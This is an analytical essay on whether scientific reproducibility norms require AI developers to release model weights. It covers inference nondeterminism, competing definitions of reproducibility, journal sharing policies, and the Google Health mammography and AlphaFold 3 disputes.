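# Whether open-science reproducibility norms justify releasing model weights

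## The argument for releasing weights, and the terms it uses

Scientists expect one another to publish results that others can check. Some researchers argue that this norm obliges the companies and institutes that build AI models to publish the models' weights, the learned numbers a model needs to run. The question has become pressing because so much research now depends on these models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles and found 157,446, dating from January 2023 to June 2026, that used a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) as a research tool or studied one. Of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.2 percent used OpenAI's proprietary GPT family. Researchers can rerun those studies only if OpenAI still offers the same model.

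### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, start from that textbook definition and call a language model "large" when developers train it on a large amount of text and people reuse what it has learned for other tasks. For English, they propose a threshold of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

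The probabilities come from a long calculation. The architecture specifies that calculation, the code carries it out, and the weights are the numbers in it that training has set. During training, software gives the model stretches of text, compares its prediction for the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developer stops training and saves the weights as a set of files. Copies saved along the way are called checkpoints.

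To run the finished model, a computer loads the weights into memory. A tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens and turns them into numbers. The code multiplies and adds these numbers with the weights to produce a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, so the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. Always taking the most probable token removes most of this variation, but not necessarily all of it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hardware, software versions and numerical precision also affect a model's behaviour.

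A model's size determines who can run it on their own hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that loading them takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and put the cost of the processors alone at $300,000 or more. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the memory and lowers the cost to about $200,000, but the rounded copy may perform a little worse and is not exactly the model that the original study used. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. Researchers without the hardware for a larger model can rent it, or pay a company that already runs the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access because a university department may be unable to use a model even when its developer has published everything.

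### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a product or programming interface (API) controlled by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed. Michaelov and colleagues stress that users see only the text they send and the text they receive. The hidden steps in between may involve more than one model, instructions that the provider adds to every query, filters on the output, or a web search. A researcher who tests ChatGPT in a browser is therefore testing the model together with whichever of these the provider uses.

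An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Michaelov and colleagues define the category strictly, requiring the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the model's whole probability distribution for any input. Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek are well-known families of open-weight models. Many people run these models on someone else's computers, but they can switch hosts or move the model to their own computers without the developer's help.

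Downloadable weights reveal little about how a model was made. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has permissively licensed weights, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the information behind its training is not open. A fully open model, such as Pythia, SmolLM or Olmo, also comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints. Companies have used "open source" to describe models released with little more than their weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses a stricter definition for AI than these companies do. As *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, the developer must release the full code for training and running the model, and describe the training data well enough for others to build a substantially equivalent model.

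The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters for checking results. A sceptic with a model's weights can confirm its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but generally needs the training data to find out whether it already contained those questions. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Dunivin accordingly warns against equating open weights with open science.

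### The argument in five premises

The argument for release runs as follows.

1. Published results must be checkable by others.
2. Checking a result that depends on a model requires that same model.
3. Only downloadable weights give lasting and independent access to a model.
4. The norm in premise 1 binds the developers of models as well as the authors of papers.
5. No stronger reason overrides the norm.

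Therefore, developers ought to release the weights of the models on which published results depend.

If premise 1 is read in a fairly demanding sense, the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all five premises are. When a published result *R* depends on a model *M*, premise 1 requires that other people be able to check *R*, and premise 2 says they can do so only if they can use *M*. *R* stays in the literature for decades, and a check means little if whoever made the claim can refuse it. So "checkable by others" has to mean checkable later on and without that party's permission. Checkers therefore need lasting and independent access to *M*, which premise 3 says only downloadable weights provide. Premise 4 places the duty to provide this access on the developer, who holds the weights. Other considerations might still outweigh that duty, but premise 5 rules this out.

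Premise 1 can be read more loosely, so that a check within a year or two, with the developer's cooperation, is enough. On that reading, it no longer connects to premise 3. Some disputes about releasing weights are really about how strictly to read premise 1.

The conclusion is also narrower than the slogan "release the weights". It does not cover models that no published result depends on, or training data, even though some results cannot be checked without that data. But it is surprisingly broad in another respect. If an outside academic pays for access to a closed model and publishes a paper that uses it, the argument gives the developer a duty that the developer did nothing to invite. Premise 4 is much easier to accept when a company publishes a paper promoting its own model's scores.

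Premise 1 is the least controversial of the five, but it requires more than weights. Rogers and Luccioni complain that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 beat fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task) on six of seven verbal reasoning tasks without saying which models or benchmarks it had chosen, so nobody could reproduce or verify the claim. Publishing GPT-4's weights would not have supplied that information.

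The case for premise 3 is mostly practical. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) states that any researcher can deploy the same version of an open-weight model that the original study used, whereas a provider may modify a closed model without documenting the change. Michaelov and colleagues agree that a downloaded version is fixed by definition, but note that a developer can update an open-weight model or take it down. They therefore advise researchers to record when and where they obtained the model and, if possible, to store a copy, which keeps that version available.

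### What follows from weaker premises

Checking a result may not always require the same model. Suppose a political scientist has a model label ten thousand newspaper articles by topic and reports a trend. A second researcher could test the trend by labelling the same articles with a different model or by hand. If that is an adequate check, the first model's developer owes the second researcher nothing, but the political scientist must publish the articles, the labels and the exact instructions. If only some results need the same model for checking, the duty to release applies only to the models behind those results.

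Relaxing the standard for a successful match does not refute premise 2. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) propose that a repeat of a study should recover the same distribution of results over many runs, but need not produce identical output. This is sensible, since models generate text partly by chance. But whoever repeats the study still has to run the original model, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's recommendations centre on open-weight models.

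Premise 3 can also fail. Michaelov and colleagues list what a closed provider could do about models that change or disappear: let users specify an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and offer assurances that make the commitment trustworthy. They knew of no provider that did all of this. If one did, premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 would support a duty to preserve the model and give access to it. Publishing the weights would be one way to meet that duty, and special access for approved researchers might be another. Advocates of release can reply that the provider's assurance is a promise by an interested party. The strength of that reply depends on how independent a check has to be, which is the issue in premise 1.

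Without premise 4 the argument no longer reaches developers at all. It becomes advice to scientists about which models to use.

### Who presses the argument and who resists it

Much of the advocacy is advice of that sort. Ai2 comes closest to the full argument. It says researchers need the data, code and checkpoints behind a model to reproduce results, and it releases its own models with all three. Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* (2026), written for the European Open Source AI Index, a database on the openness of AI models, urges researchers to use open models wherever possible because they can then keep their own copies. The political scientist Arthur Spirling has advocated open-weight models since 2023. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say his aim is transparent and auditable tools. He also co-wrote *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*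 (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024). Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, proposed a rule, quoted by Willison in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, that a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be a required point of comparison for new work. More recently, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) asked psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting.

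Other proposals would meet the norm without any new release. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommend that a study of a commercial model include an open one as a baseline, so that readers can verify at least part of the work. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes two sets of standards, with an open baseline for studies of proprietary models and a fully documented computing environment for studies of open ones.

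The best-known objection comes from AI developers and concerns premise 5. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot withdraw weights after release and can hardly monitor their use, which raises the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models, described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position challenges the argument for the most capable models but not for a great many others.

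### Other arguments for openness

Reproducibility was barely an issue in the dispute Amodei was responding to. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, that the Trump administration was weighing action, and that dozens of companies had signed a letter against restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI through the economy, strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and support American sovereignty. They also argue that open weights help security because more people can look for flaws, but they do not mention repeating published studies.

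People often give these reasons together in public debate. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), described advocates who consider broad access essential for both competition and scientific progress, and Ai2 adds to its case for open science a worry that American researchers rely on models from abroad. But the reasons have different requirements. Competition requires good current models under licences that allow commercial use, so releasing a model three generations old does not help. The reproducibility argument does apply to that old model if people still cite papers that used it, and a licence to run it for research would be enough. Sovereignty depends on who built and controls a model, which does not affect whether a result can be checked.

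Open weights also help *new* research, and this is the reason for release most easily confused with reproducibility. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights. Their review is good evidence that weights are useful to science. A duty to release weights so that others can check results needs separate support, because a developer could serve new research very well by releasing one excellent model while withholding every model that existing papers depend on.

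The popularity of open-weight models among scientists also does not show that they accept the argument. Dunivin found that 44.0 percent of 2026 papers using a single model family used an open-weight one, but Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that use, and the shares of Llama and Mistral, the main Western families, had fallen since 2025. Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin attributes the choice to cost, performance, language coverage and available platforms, along with any commitment to openness.

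## Kinds of reproducibility and which of them need the same model

Premise 2, that checking a result requires the model that produced it, is true of only some checks. Scientists distinguish between the kinds of checks but do not agree on what to call them.

### Reproducibility, replicability and robustness

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, tried to set common definitions for every scientific field. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data, code and methods under the same conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same scientific question, with newly collected data.

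The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed, instead distinguishes reproduction from replication by whose materials the second team uses. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the authors' artefacts, such as their code, and replicates it by obtaining it with artefacts the team developed independently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add robustness, which means that the same data lead to similar findings under different reasonable choices of model, version or prompt (the instructions the model receives).

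Some authors swap the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable", so readers have to check which sense is meant. ACM swapped its own definitions in 2020 to match other fields. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) calls an experiment replicable if someone else can rerun it and get the same evidence within a small margin of error. The National Academies would call that experiment reproducible. The paper recommends sharing weights to make such reruns possible, but as an additional step rather than a minimum requirement.

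Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also use "replicability" for a rerun with the same data, code and model. They use "reproducibility" to mean that the same model gives similar findings on new data. This swaps the National Academies' terms and adds a requirement to use the same model, since a replication in the Academies' sense can use another model or none. A reader who missed the difference could wrongly conclude that every new study of an old question needs the original weights.

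### Which checks need the identical weights

Reproduction in the National Academies' sense requires the weights, because they are part of the calculation that the second researcher repeats. But this applies only to the steps that the model carries out. If a political scientist uses a model to label newspaper articles and publishes the labels, anyone can recompute the reported trend without the model. The National Academies recommend publishing such intermediate results when a step is nondeterministic (the same input can give different outputs) and nobody can repeat it exactly. But nobody can tell from the published labels alone whether the model produces labels like these when given the stated instructions.

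Replication usually does not need the same weights, and a different model may serve it better, because a rerun repeats the original's mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took tweets by members of the US Congress that people had already labelled as civil or uncivil, had language models label the same tweets, and estimated the difference in incivility between the parties. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with the human labels but positive with the generative models' labels in all ten combinations of model and prompting style, and eight of those ten results were statistically significant. Rerunning any of those eight analyses with identical weights would probably have confirmed a significant result with the wrong sign.

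Switching to another generative model would not have exposed the problem either, because these models tend to fail on the same texts. When at least one model in a pair mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent if their errors were unrelated. RoBERTa, an older type of model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on human labels, made rather different mistakes and came close to the human estimate. A check with a different model is therefore most useful when the second model is of a different type.

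Testing whether a result is robust to the choice of model requires a different model by definition. Testing whether it is robust to the prompt should keep the model fixed, because a researcher who changes both the wording and the model cannot tell which one changed the result. Replication can also require the same model. For example, if the original finding is that a particular model fails at some kind of puzzle, a new study with new puzzles still has to use that model.

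So Premise 2 is too broad if "checking" includes replication. Its defenders can reply that a failed replication does not show what went wrong. When a different model and a fresh set of articles produce a different trend, the cause may be the articles, either model, or a mistake in the first study. Reproduction rules out most of these possibilities. It also turns up unexpected errors. The National Academies mention an economist who tried to reproduce earlier results and found faults in a statistics program that many researchers used.

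### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Rerunning a model with identical weights often produces different text, which is a difficulty for the argument. The most familiar cause is deliberate random sampling. A model gives every candidate token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Users who want some randomness can often make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws. But *CoRun* (2026) notes that outputs can still vary when users have fixed both the seed and the sampling settings.

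The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition can therefore change the answer, and a language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

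*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published at Thinking Machines in September 2025, showed that the order varies mainly because servers handle users' requests together in batches of different sizes. The usual software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, and no user controls that. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, but the usual software repeats its calculation exactly when it is given exactly the same set of requests. He asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and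 8 as "New York City".

Batching has a further effect on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of subnetworks can depend on the other users' requests in the batch.

A rounding difference changes the text only where the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that at about 1 percent of positions, the most probable token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the runner-up. Such near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many positions where one could occur, and after the first different token the model is continuing a different text. If each token had a 0.3 percent chance of flipping, an answer of 1,000 tokens would diverge somewhere 95 percent of the time.

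Hardware matters for the same reason, since the software adds numbers in a different order on different processors. Cooper and colleagues ran three small open-weight models on four benchmarks, using three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 percent of problems. Different text can still lead to the same final answer, but scores vary too. According to Cooper and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The set has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about three.

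Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, is in a different category because it changes the weights. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera list it among the modifications authors should disclose. If a host serves a quantized copy under the original model's name, reruns there will differ from the original results for a reason other than chance.

Some apparent nondeterminism comes from a changed input. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of problems seemed to diverge between GPUs, although they would have matched if the date had stayed the same.

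### Making a model repeat itself exactly

Engineers can remove most of this variation. Horace He wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. They also slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on this work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5 percent for He's version and 34 percent for SGLang's, and concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem.

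Exact repeatability is harder to achieve on commercial servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for it forced every other request in the batch through the slow routines, cutting the server's output by 56 percent. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it periodically against a repeatable calculation, and going back whenever the two disagree, so that only requests for repeatability require the extra computation. *CoRun* pads batches to a constant shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that routines that give the same result at every batch size are not enough by themselves, because the program that schedules requests and stores partly processed prompts must also give those routines the same input each time.

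These methods generally require the second researcher to have the same type of GPU, which may be hard to get after a few years. Cooper and colleagues removed that requirement for the largest part of the calculation by fixing the order of addition on every GPU. Divergence across their three GPU types fell to zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and to one problem in the twelfth. They tested only Nvidia hardware and models of up to 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that many papers use.

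Anyone who has the weights can adopt these methods, but only the provider can adopt them for a closed model. *LLM-42* observed in January 2026 that deterministic inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification. This would be a strong argument for downloadable weights if reproducing a result meant reproducing the text exactly. The National Academies expect exact agreement in most computational work, but allow researchers to accept a range of variation once they understand the numerical causes.

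### Matching a distribution instead of an output

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera turn this allowance into a standard for language models. They treat each run of a model as one draw from a distribution of possible results. The original researchers run the task several times and report the average and the spread. A repeat succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the reported average. Similar margins apply to the spread, the number of individual labels that change between runs, and any statistical estimates based on the labels.

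Repeated runs of the same model can produce very similar scores. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had the open-weight model Gemma 4 classify political advertisements three times, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels) were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The range within two standard deviations of the average is roughly 0.511 to 0.515, although three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. A different model would be unlikely to score within that range.

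The standard does not undermine premise 2, because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera specify that the model version and the prompt must stay fixed while the researcher draws from the distribution. They warn against model names that include "latest", because the provider changes which model those names refer to without notice. If a different model's results fall within the margins, that is evidence of robustness, but not that the original model behaved as reported. The standard even increases the need for access, because the second researcher has to run the model many times.

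It does weaken premise 3. Exact repetition requires control over the software and often the hardware, which customers of a closed provider don't have. Matching a distribution requires only that the model stay the same, since ordinary variation from batching and rounding can be counted as part of that distribution. A snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises to leave unchanged, would be enough if the provider kept the promise and never retired the snapshot.

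### How large a gap counts as a failure

Suppose a model answers 500 test questions, and on every run it has a 0.8 probability of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its score will average 80 percent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Both runs contribute chance variation to the gap between two runs' scores, so the gap's standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. About 95 percent of the time, the gap will be smaller than 1.96 times that, or roughly 5 points.

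If the original study reported 80 percent accuracy on 500 questions and a rerun scores 76 percent, the rerun has not failed, even though the model got 20 fewer questions right. A score of 74 percent would count as a failure at the 95 percent level. Even if the model's true accuracy has not changed, one rerun in twenty will fail this test by chance. If its true accuracy had fallen by 3 points, a single rerun would still pass more than three times in four.

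More runs help most when both teams do them. If the original team and the second team each average 30 runs, the threshold drops from 5 points to about 0.9. If the original team ran the model only once, 30 reruns by the second team lower it only to about 3.6, because the chance variation in the original score remains. Making up for that later requires access to the same model.

The threshold also depends on difficulty, which varies across real questions. Suppose the model always gets 375 of the questions right, always gets 75 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 50. The average is still 80 percent, but only those 50 results vary between runs, so the threshold for two single runs falls to about 2 points. A reader who sees only the reported 80 percent cannot tell how much the results vary between runs. Repeated runs can show this, which is a good reason to follow Timoneda and Vallejo Vera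 in asking authors to report the spread.

### An error or an update

Suppose the rerun scores 70 percent. The 10-point gap is far too large to be chance. The original study may have contained a mistake, such as a scoring script that marked 50 wrong answers as right, and the model's accuracy was 70 percent all along. Or the original score may have been correct, and the provider has since replaced the model with one that does worse on these questions.

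Write *a* for the model's true accuracy at the time of the original study, *b* for its accuracy now, and *e* for the amount by which an error inflated the original score. Then:

reported score − rerun score = (*a* − *b*) + *e* + chance variation

Apart from chance variation, a 10-point gap between the reported score and a rerun could come entirely from a mistake in the original result or entirely from a later update to the model. Both explanations predict the same two scores, so the scores cannot show which is right. Further reruns reduce the chance variation but still measure only the combined effect of any mistake and any update. An update can also hide a mistake. If the model's true accuracy was 70 percent and the provider later improved it to 80, a rerun will appear to confirm an inflated score of 80.

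Keeping the weights fixed makes *a* equal to *b*, apart from any effects of hardware and settings, so the gap measures the error. This is the strongest reason to accept premise 2 for reproduction. Published outputs can also expose some errors. If the original authors had released the model's 500 answers, anyone could mark them again and find the faulty script. But nobody could tell from the answers that the authors had used a different prompt or model version from the one they described.

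*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reran a study of how well GPT-4 translates computer programs from one language to another. The study reported an average success rate of 79.9 percent for programs written in Python, but 15 reruns gave a 95 percent interval of 45.6 to 55.3 percent. The study did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose one, and they also had to assemble the software for running the translated programs. The gap could come from the version, from that software or from an error in the original study, and the scores alone cannot show which. Angermeir and colleagues found that reruns like theirs fit neither ACM's definition of reproducibility, which requires the same measuring system, nor its definition of replicability.

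Naming a snapshot would have ruled out one of these possibilities, if the provider had left the snapshot unchanged. OpenAI says it makes no changes that affect the output of a fixed version, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how far this holds in practice. Someone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can compare its files byte by byte with those the original study used, and rule out an update without relying on the developer's word.

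## What the sharing norms of science ask of authors

The duty in premise 1, to publish results that others can check, is much older than language models. Sociologists, academies and journals have stated it in several versions, which differ on what an author owes, to whom and when.

### Merton's account

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known description of the norms of science in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Nobody had codified them, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation when a colleague broke one. The norm he called "communism" makes findings the common property of the scientific community, so discoverers can claim only recognition and secrecy is a violation. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement and test beliefs by evidence and logic. Universalism requires them to judge every claim by the same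 impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science more to scrutiny by fellow experts than to any special honesty among scientists.

On this account, scientists have a duty to share their findings with everyone, including findings they have not published. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, and later writers both admired and disapproved of him. The duty is broader than premise 1 because it also counts against a company that keeps a discovery secret. But it covers knowledge, and Merton said little about the equipment or samples used to produce that knowledge. A developer could publish everything it had learned from building a model and still withhold the weights. Merton saw that common ownership of findings conflicts with treating technology as private property. He noted that some scientists responded by patenting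 their inventions to keep them available to the public, and others by advocating socialism, but he did not choose between these responses.

### The 2003 report

*Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), a report by the US National Academies' National Research Council, turned these largely unwritten expectations into specific duties for life scientists. A dispute over the human genome had made the matter urgent. In 2001, *Science* published Celera's genome paper but let the company keep the sequence on its own website, under restrictions, instead of putting it in a public database. In Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, called this an aberration but said he would make another exception if the public benefit outweighed the harm of setting a precedent.

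The council's committee described publication as an exchange in which authors receive credit and disclose their findings in return. The duty to share therefore begins at publication, and a company that publishes nothing owes nothing under it. Authors owe others whatever they need to verify the findings, in a form that also lets them build on the work. Building on the work goes beyond premise 1, which covers only checking.

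How much an author must share depends on what the paper claims. The National Research Council illustrated this with imaginary papers about kangaroos. "The Complete Genome Sequence of the Kangaroo" must come with the whole genome, because the genome is the result. "Fifty-seven New Protein Kinases from the Kangaroo" must come with only the sequences of those 57 proteins, even if the researchers sequenced the entire genome to find them. If they used a custom search program, they can keep it to themselves as long as a standard program would give essentially identical results. But a paper that announces a new program for biologists to use must come with at least an executable file (a copy that runs), and ideally the source code.

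Data central to a paper should be free and online when the paper appears. Authors may supply materials, such as cell lines, on request, and may ask for a signed agreement and a modest fee. The National Research Council recommended completing the agreement and sending the material within 60 days. Authors should license patented materials for research. They may not demand co-authorship in return, because a co-author could block findings that contradict the original paper. Companies have the same duties as universities and the same right to receive what others share.

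Two of the National Research Council's rules apply to researchers who depend on someone else's property. Researchers whose contract with a sponsor forbids sharing should not publish. Authors who merely lack the right to distribute a material should tell readers how to contact its original source. A political scientist who labels articles with a closed model is closer to the second case, and could meet the rule by naming the model and its provider. Under the report's rules, the provider has no duty arising from that paper, because it did not write it. This is a problem for premise 4 whenever the author and the developer are different people.

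The committee offered its recommendations as best practice and had no power to enforce them. Participants at its workshop were deeply divided over access to large databases. The National Research Council found that 45 percent of the 56 most cited journals in the life sciences and medicine had no sharing policy. Of the 56, 41 percent had a policy on depositing data and 39 percent on sharing materials, but only one journal (2 percent) had a policy on sharing software.

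### Current guidelines and journal policies

Many more journals have rules now. The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines are a template for journals' and funders' own rules, and more than 5,000 journals and organisations declared support for the 2015 version. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version. Its main purpose is to make empirical claims verifiable, with reuse as a further benefit, so it is closer to premise 1 than the 2003 report is.

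A journal can choose among the same three requirements for data, materials and analysis code. "Disclosed" requires authors to state whether the item is available and, if so, where. "Shared and Cited" requires them to cite a copy that they or someone else deposited in a trusted repository. "Certified" also requires an independent party to confirm that the deposit follows best practice. Grant and colleagues tell journals to make appropriate exceptions, including for legal and proprietary concerns. None of the seven research practices in the guidelines specifically mentions trained models. An author who writes that a model's weights are unavailable would satisfy "Disclosed".

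*Nature*'s long-standing policy is to help readers obtain data, materials and code "upon reasonable request", as its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The *Code policy* of its publisher, Springer Nature, entitles peer reviewers to request the code they need to evaluate a paper, and lists the Nature journals among those that require authors to submit code for review. Authors who cannot share code publicly, for instance because doing so would expose patients' data, must still state whether it is available and on what conditions.

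*Science* has set a higher default. Kelner (2008) described its policy as requiring authors to give any reader all the data needed to "understand, assess, and extend" a paper's conclusions, though editors would consider special circumstances. In 2011 the editors extended the requirement to computer code.

All these rules apply to authors because of claims they have published. None requires a developer to release a model merely because it is useful or because other people's papers rely on it. The rules also leave editors considerable discretion, and two papers in *Nature* show how editors and authors have used it.

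### Google Health's breast-cancer model

In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. They reported that their model for reading mammograms produced fewer false alarms than radiologists (by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 on British data) and missed fewer cancers (by 9.4 and 2.7 points). They did not release the model. They said they could not release the training code because it depended on Google's internal tools and hardware, but that their written methods were detailed enough for others to repeat the work.

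In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* that October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that the missing code and incomplete methods undermined the original paper's scientific value. The description left out settings needed to retrain the model. Standard tools exist for packaging code with complicated dependencies. They thought sharing the trained model should be simple apart from the risk that it might reveal information about the patients whose scans it was trained on, and techniques exist to reduce that risk.

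McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published an addendum with more detail about training. They said that the main components of their system were already open source, that much of the remaining code only moved data around Google's computers and would help nobody else, and that researchers could apply for access to the British scans. They would not release the model because it was medical software that regulators had not yet reviewed, and people might rely on its predictions.

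The reply is better on replicability than on reproducibility. A fuller description helps another team train a similar model, but the scores in the paper came from one particular set of weights. Under the 2003 report's test, the weights are central to a claim that this system outperforms radiologists. The worry about patients is serious, but it is a reason to restrict clinical use, which a research-only agreement could do.

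Google and several British hospitals and universities have since tested a later version on the mammograms of 115,973 women, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. It detected 54.1 percent of cancers, including those found only later, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer, compared with 95.2 percent for the reader. This supports the general finding of 2020, but it is not an independent check of the original scores because the developer took part and the model had changed.

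The same study gives a reason for wanting such checks. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system alongside normal screening at two services, it initially flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for recall, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and the 2023 scans differed enough that they had to reset it. Hospitals with a copy of the 2020 model could have looked for such problems in their own scans.

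### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, came with code and weights that anyone could download. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released neither for its successor when they published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The new model also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The companies supplied pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary notation), named the public databases they trained on, and published the model's predictions for one benchmark. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial purposes.

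Within a week, ten scientists had sent *Nature* an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), which made three main complaints. First, Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten, had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Second, the website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for such molecules were among the paper's main claims. Third, turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and nobody could be sure that the result matched the original. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

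The daily limit made outside testing slow but not impossible. The paper's main test set contains 8,856 molecular complexes, so one person making ten predictions a day would need almost two and a half years to run each complex once. DeepMind soon doubled the limit, and a reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested getting a dozen students to log in. Together, these changes would cut the time to about 37 days. Elofsson, in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, tested the model in a contest to predict unpublished structures while it was available only through the website. However, extra accounts would not let researchers test molecules that the website refused.

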